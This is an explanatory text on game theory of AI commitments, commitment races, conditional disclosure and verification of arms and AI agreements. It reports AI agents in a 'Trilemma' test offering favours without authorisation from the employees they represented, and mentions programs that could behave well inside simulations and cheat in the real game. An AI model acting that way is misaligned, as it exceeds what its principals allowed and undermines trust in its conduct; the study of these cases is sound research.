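The certificate has to be more reliable when misplaced trust does more harm. With the Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs above, cooperating with an agent that displays a peaceful program is worthwhile if the chance that it will defect anyway is below 50 per cent. If the payoff for cooperating with a defector were −21 instead of −3, that chance would have to be below 5 per cent.

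## How binding commitments can cause conflict, and ways to limit them

Commitment devices such as escrow can make threats as well as promises credible. In the one-shot threat game, the threatener backs down if the target refuses, because it would lose 4 by carrying out the threat. If it first puts 5 in escrow, on terms that forfeit the money if it backs down, it loses less by carrying out the threat. The target can check those terms, so it gives up the 10. Two parties to a peace agreement could use the same escrow service with a different condition.

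Extortionists also benefit from credible promises. Hammond and colleagues mention ransomware, which locks a victim's data until the victim pays. Victims have more reason to pay if the hacker can make a binding commitment to restore the data. A rule that allowed commitment devices for promises but banned them for threats would therefore still help some extortionists.

### Commitment races

Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, considers agents that can bind themselves, choose purely by expected consequences and don't care how the present situation came about. He calls them bullies because they threaten anyone who seems likely to give in and unlikely to retaliate, and cowards because they give in to credible threats unless this would damage their reputation too much. Among such agents, the first to make a commitment can largely control what the others do. For example, in the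 game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws away the steering wheel wins, provided the other driver can still steer. A potential victim can likewise bind itself to refuse before anyone threatens it.

Each agent wants to commit before its rivals do, when it still knows little about them. All of them would do better if everyone waited and learned more, but an agent that waits alone may find that a rival has already committed. Who counts as first depends on which commitments each agent knows about when it makes its own, not on clock time, so an agent that predicts a rival's commitment may submit to it before the rival has made it.

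The worst outcomes occur when agents make commitments without knowing about each other's. In a research agenda from April 2026, the Center on Long-Term Risk imagines two AIs that can each lock a successor into demanding 60 per cent of a contested resource. Each AI needs time to verify what the other has done, so both may lock in the demand before either finds out about the other's. Their successors would then demand 120 per cent of the resource between them.

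An exception could prevent this clash, but each AI has a reason to leave it out. With the exception, an AI demands 60 per cent unless it verifies that the other has made an incompatible commitment. If the other AI can read this, it knows that its rival will withdraw when faced with any large demand, so it can commit to demanding 80 or 90 per cent. The rival foresees this and leaves the exception out. If both AIs include it, neither demand stands and they have to bargain again, but each would have gained by being the only one without the exception.

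Kokotajlo considers the objection that capable agents would see the disaster coming. He replies that the pressure to commit early may make them act before they have thought enough. He also thinks AI systems will find it easier to bind themselves than people do, because they can alter their own code, whereas a person can't take on a lifelong commitment to revenge at will. He isn't certain the problem is big. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, a post from April 2025, initially argued that an artificial superintelligence (ASI) could resist a rival's influence by not simulating the rival until it had committed itself. Its author soon reported a potentially fatal flaw, and now claims only that the proposed solution would stop a small overlap between demands from escalating to disaster.

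### Careful commitments in a game of Chicken

The illustrative payoffs below show how much agents might lose in a commitment race. Two agents, A and B, dispute a resource worth 1, and each decides whether to commit to a large demand. A's payoff is listed first.

| | B holds back | B commits |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.2, 0.8 |
| A commits | 0.8, 0.2 | −2, −2 |

This game has three Nash equilibria. In one only A commits, in another only B does, and in the third each commits with some probability. If B commits with probability q, A expects 0.8(1 − q) − 2q from committing and 0.5(1 − q) + 0.2q from holding back. These are equal when q = 0.12. The game is symmetrical, so in the third equilibrium each agent commits with probability 0.12, and both commit in 1.44 per cent of cases. Each agent then expects a payoff of 0.464. The shortfall from 0.5 comes entirely from the cases where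 both commit, because the payoffs add up to 1 in every other outcome.

In the Effective Altruism Foundation agenda, Clifton proposes "careful commitments", in which an agent binds itself to carry out a threat unless the other agrees to a particular split of the prize. Normally, the agent would demand the whole prize. Clifton suggests using the random equilibrium to estimate what each agent could expect otherwise. Here, any split that gives A between 0.464 and 0.536 is better for both than that estimate. If both commit only to an even split, each gets 0.5 and their commitments don't conflict. A careful commitment also protects the agent that makes it, since a rival that sees it in time would get −2 by insisting on 0.8. Clifton adds that the reasoning still applies if the agents aren't sure who has a commitment device, as long as the stakes are high enough.

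The scheme fails if the agents calculate different splits. Two of the best-known standards of fairness in bargaining theory are the Nash solution, which maximises the product of the two agents' gains, and the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, which gives each agent the same fraction of the most it could have gained. Both give an even split in the game above, but they often differ in less symmetrical cases. Suppose that A can use the whole of a resource, B can use only half of it, and neither gets anything without a deal. The Nash solution gives each agent half. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives A two thirds and B one third, because each then gets two thirds of its maximum. If A has committed to the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution and B to the Nash solution, their demands add up to seven sixths of the resource.

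Kokotajlo uses these two standards in a story about two artificial general intelligences (AGIs). To resist bullying, each modifies itself to punish heavily anyone who demands more than a fair share. One defines fairness by the Nash solution and the other by the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. When they meet many years later, they get stuck in an all-out war, although each meant only to defend itself.

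Agents with the same standard can still clash if they estimate the payoffs slightly differently. In the game of Chicken above, careful commitments are better than the random equilibrium only if the two splits conflict less than 1.44 per cent of the time, which would be hard for agents that have never met to achieve. Clifton therefore suggests committing to a more robust procedure, such as taking turns to make offers. In his later work on conflict between AGIs, he describes layers of commitments, where agents whose first commitments conflict must try a second bargaining process, then a third, and so on, before they fight.

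He also mentions a proposal by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, for bargaining between agents with different ideas of fairness. An agent refuses an excessive demand just often enough to make it unprofitable. Suppose B demands 0.8 and A refuses 11 per cent of the time. B can then expect about 0.49, slightly less than it would get from an even split, so it has no reason to exploit A's willingness to back down. Two agents that honestly disagree about fairness will still avoid a fight most of the time. But A expects about −0.04 against such a demand, so it benefits from the policy only if B knows about it beforehand and changes its behaviour.

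### Smart contracts as instruments of coercion

Smart contracts already provide a simple form of binding commitment. *Game theory on the blockchain* (Hall-Andersen and Schwartzbach, 2021) models a smart contract as a way for players to remove some of their own later moves, such as the option to drop a threat. Going first is never a disadvantage in this model, because a player can always deploy an empty contract that commits it to nothing. A contract can also depend on the contract the other player chooses afterwards, which lets the first player punish the second for choosing the wrong one.

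*Which Games are Unaffected by Absolute Commitments?* (Landis and Schwartzbach, 2023) describes a game in which one player has a coin and can keep it or hand it over. The other player can then trigger nuclear annihilation. The second player's threat to do so is empty, so the first player keeps the coin. But if the second player can first deploy a contract that triggers annihilation unless it gets the coin, the first player hands it over.

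Conditional commitments can also undermine deterrence. New British prime ministers write letters of last resort to tell submarine commanders what to do if a nuclear strike destroys the government. The possibility that the prime minister has ordered retaliation should discourage an attack. Landis and Schwartzbach imagine that enemy spies can read the letter, and that the enemy has already ordered its submarines to strike if the letter contains an order to retaliate. The prime minister must then choose between provoking an attack and leaving the country undefended. A prime minister who could commit first could instead threaten to attack unless the enemy rules out retaliation.

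Landis and Schwartzbach call a game "Stackelberg resilient" if its equilibrium payoffs stay the same when players can make such commitments, in any order. They analysed two escrow mechanisms, which hold a payment until a trade is complete. One is resilient, but in the other the seller can use a commitment to force the buyer to dispute the delivery of an item that actually arrived, so the buyer loses its deposit. Escrow can therefore enable coercion if its rules are badly designed.

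They also prove that if a game is resilient when a given number of players can commit, it is still resilient when fewer can. Giving the victim a commitment device is a poor defence, because a viable attack still works if the new commitment comes last in the sequence. In principle, the operator of a marketplace for AI agents could test its rules for resilience before opening. An efficient test exists for two players who can observe all earlier moves, but with three or more players the problem is computationally intractable in general.

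Threateners might also use contracts to hire others. *The Ring of Gyges* (Juels, Kosba and Shi, 2016) warned that smart contracts could support markets for leaked secrets, stolen cryptographic keys and physical crimes, since they let people do business under pseudonyms without a trusted intermediary. A threatener with access to such a market could threaten harm that it couldn't inflict on its own. The paper called for both policy and technical safeguards.

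### Why a little more credibility can make things worse

As Clifton warns, a partial improvement in credibility could increase the total losses from conflict, for example by encouraging agents to threaten more often.

Suppose a threatener's commitment device works with probability b. If the device fails, the threatener drops the matter. As before, the threatener gains 10 if the threat succeeds and loses 1 by binding itself. If it carries out the threat, it loses 4 and the target loses 25. Half of all targets would lose 5 by yielding and the other half would lose 20, and the threatener can't tell the two groups apart. The first group yields when b is above 0.2 and the second when b is above 0.8.

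| Chance that the device works | Who yields | Threats carried out per 100 encounters | Average loss from them per encounter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Nobody, so threatening doesn't pay | 0 | 0 |
| 0.3 | Half of targets | 15 | 4.35 |
| 0.7 | Half of targets | 35 | 10.15 |
| 0.9 | All targets | 0 | 0 |

At 0.1 the device is too unreliable to be worth using. At 0.3 it frightens enough targets to make threats profitable, but the rest still refuse, and some of them have the threat carried out against them. Further improvements raise the losses until the more stubborn targets give in too. Threateners then never have to carry out a threat, because every target gives in. A developer who improves commitment devices would want to know which row matches reality, but nobody has measured this for AI agents.

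### Requiring every party's consent

One way to limit commitments is to let them take effect only if every party accepts them. Dafoe and colleagues suggest that such multilateral commitments may favour cooperation over coercion. Both players in a Prisoner's Dilemma have good reason to accept a contract that punishes defection, but the target of extortion has no reason to accept a device that will harm it if it refuses to pay. *A Benchmark for Multi-Party Negotiation Games from Real Negotiation Data* (2026) describes an existing framework of this kind, Markov Commitment Games, in which agents propose joint commitments that restrict their later actions only if the others accept. The framework's developers evaluated it mainly on small games with simple payoff tables.

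Consent is a safeguard only if the parties are free to refuse. A threatener with another way to hurt the target can demand the target's consent. Two agents could also agree on a commitment to attack a third, unless the third agent's consent is also required. But if everyone affected by a commitment had to accept it, a defensive alliance could not bind itself to fight an aggressor, because the aggressor would refuse.

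The rule would weaken deterrence most by preventing agents from binding themselves unilaterally to retaliate against an attack. Two rivals could still agree on automatic penalties for whichever of them breaks a treaty, so the rule would weaken deterrence least between agents that already have some interest in a deal. A peaceful agent would be more exposed to a rival that refuses to sign anything.

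If offers made by AI agents took effect automatically, the agents could bind people to deals they had never seen, so a consent rule would also have to cover the people the agents act for. *Trilemma* (2026) describes a test in which AI agents acted for two employees and could negotiate with each other. Of 180 agents, 31 offered the other side a favour, such as a review or a promise to return the favour later, without authorisation from the employee who would have had to honour it. Claude Opus 5 made such offers in 11 of 20 cases and GPT-5.6 Sol in none. The offers were harmless and almost never affected the outcome.

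### Keeping commitments revocable

An agent that can revoke a commitment can correct a mistake, such as a demand that turns out to conflict with someone else's. Hammond and colleagues recommend research on AI systems that can renegotiate their commitments fairly and transparently when circumstances change. But if an agent can revoke a commitment whenever it likes, rivals can make larger demands, as in the Center on Long-Term Risk's example, and the agent's promise to keep the peace is no more reliable than one made without a commitment device.

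A better rule might allow parties to cancel a commitment only if everyone it affects agrees. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player could not break a contract to cooperate, because the other player would refuse to cancel it. With a threat, however, both sides would gain by cancelling once the target has refused to pay, since the threatener saves 4 and the target saves 25. The target will always agree, so the threatener is no more bound than if it had made no commitment, and its threat is empty again. The rule therefore preserves promises and removes threats, at least in one-shot games where the threatener has no reputation to protect.

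Requiring a cancellation clause in commitment devices would remove deterrent threats as well. After an attack, the victim and the attacker may both prefer to cancel a damaging retaliation, and an attacker that foresees this has less to fear. Threateners would also choose devices without the clause if they could get them, so the rule would only work if someone could require the clause in every device, including those that agents build for themselves.

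### Barring automatic retaliation

Automatic retaliation is the most extreme form of an irrevocable threat. During the Cold War, the Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand, to guarantee a nuclear launch even if an attack had incapacitated its leaders. Such a system keeps the threat credible even though retaliation is pointless once deterrence has failed. But it also removes the last chance to notice that the attack was a false alarm, or that the other side has a similar system.

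A ban on automated retaliation would reduce deterrence by an amount that depends on what people would do without it. The letters of last resort rely on officers who might disobey, but an attacker can't count on them disobeying. If the attacker thinks humans would very probably retaliate, automation adds little deterrence. It adds more when a first strike could kill everyone with the authority to respond, or when retaliation would be so destructive that nobody expects a human to order it.

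Suppose that automatic retaliation reduces the chance of an attack from 1 per cent a year to 0.2 per cent, and that a war started by mistake would be as bad as one started on purpose. The system then reduces the expected harm from war only if its chance of malfunctioning is below 0.8 per cent a year. If automatic retaliation made every war twice as destructive, including those started on purpose, the limit would fall to 0.3 per cent. Nobody can estimate such small probabilities well for a system that has never faced a real attack. Rules short of a total ban, such as requiring human approval or a delay before retaliation, would keep some of the deterrent effect.

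### Restricting commitment power

Hammond and colleagues propose specifying which kinds of binding commitments AI agents may make, and in which domains. They cite existing efforts to keep AI out of the nuclear chain of command. Regulators could, for example, let a purchasing agent commit itself to pay for goods but prevent an agent that controls weapons or a power grid from committing itself to cause damage.

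The main danger of a ban on commitments is that only some agents will obey it. In the game of Chicken above, if A obeys the ban and B does not, B can commit safely and take 0.8. In the coin example, extortion works even if only one player has a commitment device. Agents that obey the ban would be unable to retaliate automatically or to bind themselves to refuse extortion. Binding oneself to refuse extortion harms nobody directly and makes threats less attractive, so a good restriction would allow it, although the two kinds of commitment can be hard to separate. If an agent commits to refuse any deal below what it considers fair, it is protecting itself from extortion by its own standard, but a rival with a different standard will see an excessive demand.

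A commitment influences other agents only if they know about it, so a threatener can't hide its device from everyone. This makes a ban somewhat easier to enforce, but the threatener could still show the device to the target alone, and a frightened target might not report it.

### Developing cooperative commitments first

The Center on Long-Term Risk wants to promote "differential progress on cooperative commitments", which means advancing commitments that help agents cooperate ahead of those that help them coerce. Its agenda concentrates on safe Pareto improvements, which are changes to how agents bargain that leave each agent at least as well off as it would have been otherwise, whatever the agents' original strategies were. Another candidate is the type of contract developed in *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026), which language-model agents negotiate and execute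 themselves. The paper also introduces CT-Bench, a benchmark that tests whether self-interested agents can cooperate when they bargain over several resources, so that a deal can benefit both sides.

This approach would weaken deterrence the least, because it takes no existing threats away from anyone, but for the same reason it does nothing directly about agents that can already make binding threats. Its success also depends on how well the two kinds of commitment can be kept separate, since methods for checking what a successor AI will do would help agents make binding threats as well as treaties. Contracts that need both signatures are easier to limit to cooperation than general tools for inspecting or modifying an agent are.

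The Center on Long-Term Risk also worries that training AI systems to be cautious about commitments could make them delay helpful commitments for too long. It therefore plans to look for narrow reasoning failures in current models, such as endorsing a commitment that unwisely rules out a safe Pareto improvement, and to avoid changing the models' bargaining behaviour more broadly.

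## Revealing and verifying private information

Agents that could bind themselves to any deal may still fight if one of them doesn't know how strong the other is. Suppose A and B dispute a prize worth 1, and each would lose 0.1 by going to war, whoever wins. A would win with probability 0.8 if B is weak and 0.4 if B is strong. B knows its own strength, but A considers both cases equally likely. A demands a share of the prize, and B accepts or fights.

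A weak B expects 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1 from war, so it accepts any demand up to 0.9. A strong B expects 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5, so it rejects any demand above 0.5. A therefore has two sensible demands: 0.5, which either type accepts, and 0.9, which only a weak B accepts.

| A's demand | If B is weak | If B is strong | A's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | B accepts, A gets 0.5 | B accepts, A gets 0.5 | 0.5 |
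| 0.9 | B accepts, A gets 0.9 | B fights, A expects 0.3 | 0.6 |

A demands 0.9, knowing that this will lead to war half the time, because a weak B would concede so much.

If B could prove its strength, A would demand 0.9 from a weak B and 0.5 from a strong one. Nobody would fight, and A would average 0.7. B would get 0.1 if weak and 0.5 if strong, the same as without proof. A's gain of 0.1 comes entirely from avoiding the wars. B's word alone would not be enough, because a weak B would also claim to be strong to get 0.5 instead of 0.1.

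These results depend on A's initial estimate of the chance that B is strong. A does better by demanding 0.9 only if that estimate is below two thirds. If it is 0.7, A demands 0.5 and there is no war, but proof would now leave a weak B 0.4 worse off. An unreliable report could even start a war. Suppose A receives one that is equally likely to lower its estimate to 0.5 or raise it to 0.9. If the estimate falls to 0.5, A demands 0.9 and a strong B fights, so war breaks out in 25 per cent of cases, up from zero. Clifton's warning about partial improvements also covers disclosure, and this is one way it could come true.

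### The unravelling argument

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom explained why agents that can prove favourable facts may end up revealing everything. Suppose agents have strengths of 1, 2, 3 or 4 in equal numbers, and everyone treats a silent agent as having the average strength of silent agents. If all are silent, that average is 2.5, so agents of strength 4 gain by proving their strength. The average among the remaining silent agents falls to 2, so agents of strength 3 prove theirs too. It then falls to 1.5, and agents of strength 2 do the same. Only agents of strength 1 stay silent, so others can infer their strength.

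If this always worked, a reliable way to prove strength would be enough to end wars over hidden strength. *From Design to Disclosure* (Ali, Kleiner and Zhang, 2024) lists some known obstacles. Showing evidence may be costly, and the audience may be unsure whether the agent has any or may be too naive to draw conclusions from silence. If many agents of strength 4 could not prove their strength, weaker agents could stay silent and be mistaken for them.

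Ali and colleagues study another obstacle, which is that an audience can use the information to take the whole gain from a deal. A seller who learns exactly what a product is worth to a buyer can charge exactly that. Similarly, the strong B above gets 0.5 whether or not it proves its strength, so it would stay silent if proof reduced its payoff even slightly. A could solve this by committing to demand only 0.45 from a B that proves it is strong. A would then average 0.675, still more than 0.6, and a strong B would gain 0.05. Ali and colleagues find that without such a commitment, voluntary disclosure can lead to almost anything from complete openness to complete silence, depending on which equilibrium the agents play.

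Unravelling can also fail when the audience has only a few possible responses. *Withholding Verifiable Information* (Shishkin, Titova and Zhang, 2022) analyses this case. The target in the one-shot threat game can only yield or refuse, and should yield if it thinks the threatener is bound with probability above 0.4. Suppose the reliability of threateners' commitment devices is spread evenly between 0 and 1. A target that knows nothing more estimates 0.5 and yields. A threatener with a perfect device therefore gains nothing by proving it, and if it stays silent, targets can't tell it from a threatener with a useless device. In another equilibrium, targets assume the worst about the device of anyone who shows no proof, which makes them safer from bluffs because only threateners with fairly reliable devices succeed.

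### When proof of strength exposes a weakness

A strong agent may also refuse to prove its strength because the proof would reveal something else. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) gives an example in which a country's army is weak or strong, and the country has a weak point in one of two places. The country's rival can launch a sneak attack on either place, whether or not the two go to war. Inspectors who assess the army will also find the weak point.

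Suppose, for illustration, that A gains 0.1 and B loses 0.3 if A makes a sneak attack on the right place, while A loses 0.2 if it attacks the wrong place. If A has to guess, it would lose 0.05 on average by attacking, so it doesn't attack. An inspection would show A where to attack. A strong B could get at most 0.7 from any settlement A would accept, and the sneak attack would reduce this to 0.4. B expects 0.5 from war, so it keeps the inspectors out and fights.

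Clifton points out that unravelling would work here if B could reveal its strength without revealing the weak point. But this may be difficult because the same inspectors see both.

### Conditional disclosure

DiGiovanni and Clifton's five-step solution lets agents reveal information only to those who have bound themselves not to misuse it.

1. Each agent learns its own private information, such as B's strength and the location of its weak point.
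2. Each agent submits a commitment device without seeing the others' devices. The device determines who receives the agent's information and what the agent then does, and both can depend on the other devices.
3. If every device is the one the agents expected, each agent reveals everything to the others in a form they can check.
4. The devices carry out the agreed moves. In the example, A offers a share that reflects B's true strength and leaves the weak point alone.
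5. If one agent has submitted a different device, the others share their information among themselves but not with that agent. They then hold it to the lowest payoff they can impose.

A does learn where the weak point is, but only after it has given up the option of attacking it.

DiGiovanni and Clifton prove a folk theorem for these devices, under which agents can reach a set of average payoffs in equilibrium if and only if the payoffs meet two conditions. First, the payoffs must be feasible, as in the commitment folk theorem of Kalai and colleagues, except that the choice of moves may depend on everyone's true information. Second, each agent, knowing only its own information, must expect at least as much as it could secure if the others punished it and withheld their information. Peaceful settlements that waste nothing can meet both conditions.

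An earlier theorem by Françoise Forges, for agents that cannot verify each other's information, required as a third condition that no agent could gain by pretending to have different information. The peaceful outcome in the opening example does not meet this condition, because a weak B would gain 0.4 by posing as strong. In some bargaining problems, no efficient outcome meets it. Verified disclosure removes the need for the condition because B can no longer lie about its strength.

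The theorem assumes that agents start with the same probabilities for each other's private information, that each can prove exactly what it knows, and that all trust a common source of random numbers. The devices must also be readable and binding. DiGiovanni and Clifton acknowledge that neither human institutions nor the AI systems of the time came close to this. Like Kalai and colleagues' theorem, theirs doesn't show which equilibrium agents will choose.

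### Conditional disclosure in programs

The devices in the theorem cooperate only with the exact devices specified in advance. DiGiovanni and Clifton therefore also designed a program that decides whether to cooperate based on other programs' behaviour. It builds on Oesterheld's simulation design and keeps the small chance of cooperating regardless of what the others would do. The program simulates the others to check whether they would reveal their information and then make the agreed move. If they would, it does the same. Otherwise, it punishes them.

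Each simulated program runs simulations of its own, so the number of simulations grows exponentially. To make sure the simulations end, each program has a small chance of cooperating without simulating further. A shared random signal determines when this happens, so all the programs stop together. The signal doesn't tell a program how deep in the chain it is, because a program that knew it was inside a simulation could behave well there and cheat in the real game.

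Because the program sometimes cooperates blindly, others can exploit it a little. DiGiovanni and Clifton's formula implies that a cheat can gain up to about 11 per cent of the largest payoff in the game if the chance of cooperating blindly is 5 per cent, and up to about 2 per cent if the chance is 1 per cent. But their proof that the simulations end relies on blind cooperation occurring at two successive levels, which takes 420 levels on average at 5 per cent and 10,100 at 1 per cent. A program that is harder to exploit therefore takes much longer to run.

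### Inspecting copies

Agents that read each other's code face another problem, because the code may contain private information. One remedy is to keep an agent's private information separate from the code for its strategy and show only the strategy code.

DiGiovanni and Clifton also suggest that agents place copies of themselves in a secure box. The copies can read each other completely but can't act outside the box. They work out what each agent's device would reveal and do, and report only that. If a copy tries to send out anything that another agent's device has withheld, the box deletes its contents. The agents need no mediator, but they must trust the box, and each must be sure the copy it inspects is genuine.

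*Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) objects that revealing strategies or source code may be impractical and may lead to incompatible commitments. DiGiovanni and Clifton concede part of this, noting that commitments may be implicit in a neural network's weights and that agents whose developers never coordinated might be unable to understand each other's commitments. Clifton adds that a very complex civilisation's willingness to fight might depend on so many things that others could discover it only by running expensive simulations.

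### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Cryptographers introduced the idea in the 1980s. A common illustration uses two balls, one red and one green, that look identical to a colour-blind man. He hides them behind his back, swaps them or not, and shows them again. A friend who can see the colours tells him each time whether he swapped them. Someone guessing would be right half the time, so the chance of guessing correctly 20 times in a row is less than one in a million. After 20 correct answers, the man is convinced that the balls differ, but he still doesn't know which is red.

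In the same way, B could prove that its strength exceeds some threshold while hiding the exact figure and the weak point. It would lock its figures in an encrypted record that it couldn't alter, then prove the statement about that record. The proof covers only the record, so somebody still has to check that the missiles listed in it exist.

This gap is narrower for AI agents, because many of the relevant facts about them are already recorded in code and data. But producing a proof about a large AI model takes far more computing power than running the model. The agent must also show that this model controls its actions.

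Secure multi-party computation, a related technique, lets several parties calculate a result from inputs they keep secret from each other. A and B could each enter the smallest share they would accept and learn only whether a deal is possible. The technique doesn't prevent either of them from lying about its input.

### Hardware that forgets

Software agents may be able to forget what they have seen, which human negotiators can't do at will. *Conditional Recall* (Schlegel and Sun, 2025) analyses agents that can commit to forgetting information. In its example, an American agent in the Soviet Union wants to sell the KGB a list of US spies. The KGB won't pay before it has checked the names, and has no reason to pay afterwards. If it could bind itself to forget the list unless it paid, it could check the names and the sale could go ahead.

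Schlegel and Sun propose using trusted execution environments, which are sealed areas of a computer chip. The owner of the computer can't read or change what happens inside, and outsiders can check cryptographically which program is running there. An agent acting for A could enter such an environment, examine all of B's records, agree on a settlement and leave with only the terms. A would learn from the terms that B is strong, but not where B's weak point is.

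Such hardware already exists. Schlegel and Sun cite tests in which this protection slowed language models on Nvidia's Hopper chips by no more than 7 per cent. But researchers have broken into these environments by measuring a chip's timing or its patterns of memory access. A state might also suspect a foreign manufacturer of adding a secret way to read the contents. Two companies might accept these risks, but a state probably would not if it were hiding the weak point of its nuclear forces.

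### Transparency against security in arms control

The history of arms control provides evidence on how often fear of exposure prevents a deal. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that inspections must be likely enough to detect cheating to deter the inspected state from arming in secret. The inspections also mustn't reveal so much that the inspecting state would rather attack, or build up its own forces, than keep the deal.

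Suppose that B gains 3 by arming undetected and loses 2 if A catches it. Inspections that detect a fraction d of violations deter B only if d is above 0.6. Suppose the inspections also reveal B's defences, so that A could gain 5d by attacking, and that keeping the deal is worth 2 to A. A keeps the deal only if d is no more than 0.4, so no level of inspection both deters B and stops A from attacking. If inspectors learned less about B's defences and A's gain from attacking fell to 3d, any d between 0.6 and about 0.67 would achieve both.

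In Coe and Vaynman's model, a deal is always possible if inspections reveal nothing of military use, however tempting it is to cheat. With perfect monitoring, cheating leaves both sides no worse off than if they had never made the deal, and they save the cost of arming for as long as the deal lasts.

Iraq, one of Coe and Vaynman's cases, had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, though it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. It still obstructed inspectors, especially at Saddam Hussein's palaces and at the Special Security Office, which was responsible both for hiding the weapons programmes and for protecting Saddam. The United States was supporting attempts to overthrow him, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. Senior American officials took the obstruction as evidence that Iraq had something to hide. This inference follows from the unravelling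 argument, but it was wrong because Iraq had another reason for secrecy, which was to protect Saddam. Coe and Vaynman conclude that the 2003 war would have been avoided if Iraq had not had this second reason, which is a strong claim about a war with several proposed causes.

Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships by treaty, but not armies or air forces. Warships took years to build and spies could easily count them, so the treaties didn't need inspections. Civilian aircraft factories could quickly switch to bombers, and only inspectors could have checked what they were making. Britain resisted inspections partly because its stocks of war material had fallen dangerously low. If France had found out, it would have doubted Britain's promise to protect it from Germany.

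The United States and the Soviet Union solved the problem in the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, which eliminated a class of missiles. Early American proposals for "anytime anywhere" inspections alarmed both militaries because the inspectors would have seen other weapons too. Negotiators later agreed on narrower inspections, including a sensor at a missile factory that showed whether a departing missile was a banned type but hid the technical details of permitted ones. The Soviet leadership had also come to suspect that its generals opposed inspections mainly to hide waste and incompetence.

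The arms races in these cases account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries, so the problem is important. But Coe and Vaynman chose a few varied cases, so we can't tell from them how often secrecy is the decisive obstacle to an agreement. In a 2026 book, Vaynman instead emphasises that uncertainty after a change of leadership or social unrest can make rivals more willing to sign one.

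When designing an agreement, it helps to ask which other secrets inspectors could learn while checking compliance. Coe and Vaynman use this risk to explain why the nuclear deal with Iran provided for close monitoring of reactors and centrifuge plants but not of military bases. They also suggest that better sensors and more open societies would reduce the need for intrusive inspections, as would a trusted third party that reports only whether a state has complied.

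### Verifying agreements about AI

A bargain to limit AI development would need verification. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Summary* (2026) discusses the goals of tracking where AI chips are, checking that they aren't training large models, and certifying tests of what a model can do. It summarises a 2024 report, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, in which Scher and Thiergart found that many of the ideal tools were not yet technically feasible, but thought that physical inspection of data centres could often replace them.

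AI chips should be easier to track than most weapons components, because a single company, TSMC, makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced ones, according to the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025). Large data centres are also slow to build and hard to hide. It is harder to tell what the computation inside them is for, since the same chips can serve civilian or military purposes. An inspector who looks closely enough to tell the difference may also see a company's models or a government's secrets. A device that reported only whether a large training run was under way would avoid this problem.

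*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), which draws on 18 expert interviews, finds that it is largely unclear how to combine such tools so that they cover each other's weak points without creating new ones.

Governments have not yet agreed on verification measures for AI. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reported that the dialogue would meet by November. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) notes that neither the dialogue nor the channel comes with any means of verification or enforcement, and classes both as voluntary confidence-building measures. In November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that the two presidents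 had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made using AI, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included this. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, wants the United States to use the dialogue to prepare verification measures.

### What disclosure tells a threatener

The main danger of disclosure is that a threatener can learn what a target values and how much it can pay. Suppose half of all targets can pay 16 and half only 4, and a threatener can't tell them apart. Each threat loses it 7, from binding itself and from the punishment it expects, and carrying out the threat loses it 4 more. If it demands 16 from everyone, half refuse, and it makes 6 per target on average before subtracting the 7. If it demands 4, everyone pays, and it makes 4 per target. Both amounts are less than 7,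 so it threatens nobody.

If targets' finances became visible, the threatener would demand 16 from each of the richer ones and make a profit of 9 each time. Disclosure would therefore make extortion profitable in a case where there had been no threats. Disclosure does prevent failed threats, since the threatener no longer demands more than a target can pay, but here there were none to prevent. Revealing what a target cares about most has a similar effect, because the threatener no longer has to guess which harm would frighten the target.

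A fact is safer for an agent to reveal if it makes an attack or a threat less attractive regardless of the recipient's intentions, and if the agent can prove it without revealing anything else.

| Fact | How revealing it could help | What a threatener could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Strength exceeds a stated threshold | Discourages attacks based on underestimates | Little, if weak points stay hidden |
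| A binding policy of refusing extortion | Makes threats less profitable | Little, unless the policy has exceptions |
| Compliance with an agreed limit, as a yes or no | Lets others keep to the limit too | Little, unless the limit itself leaves the agent vulnerable |
| Detailed plans and locations of forces | Allows a more accurate settlement | Plan an attack |
| The worst offer the agent would accept | Makes it easier to find a deal | Demand everything up to that point |
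| What the agent values most | Helps the sides find useful trades | Aim the threat at it |

Letting agents prove even the safer facts can harm those with nothing favourable to prove. Once strong agents routinely prove that they exceed a threshold, everyone can infer that the rest fall below it. Insurance customers face similar pressure, since withholding a genetic test may make them look like bad risks. As Ali and colleagues recount, the US Congress responded in 2008 by prohibiting health insurers from basing contracts on genetic test results. A marketplace for AI agents could likewise prohibit them from basing demands on each other's finances or vulnerabilities, although it would need a way to detect violations.

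## Mediators, guarantors and reputation

Agents that can't prove their strength may still avoid a war if a third party carries information between them, enforces a deal, or keeps a record of how agents have behaved. These jobs need different powers, so a third party that does one well may be a bad choice for another.

### When any procedure can guarantee peace

Some wars can't be prevented by any negotiating procedure. Fey and Ramsay, in *Uncertainty and Incentives in Crisis Bargaining*, worked out which ones for two countries that dispute a divisible prize. They considered every possible procedure, including direct offers, mediation and arbitration, provided that either country could reject the final terms and fight. By the revelation principle, whatever happens in an equilibrium of a complicated procedure would also happen in a simple one where each country reports its private information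 and has no reason to lie. This makes the problem manageable, because if no simple procedure of this kind always keeps the peace, no other procedure does either.

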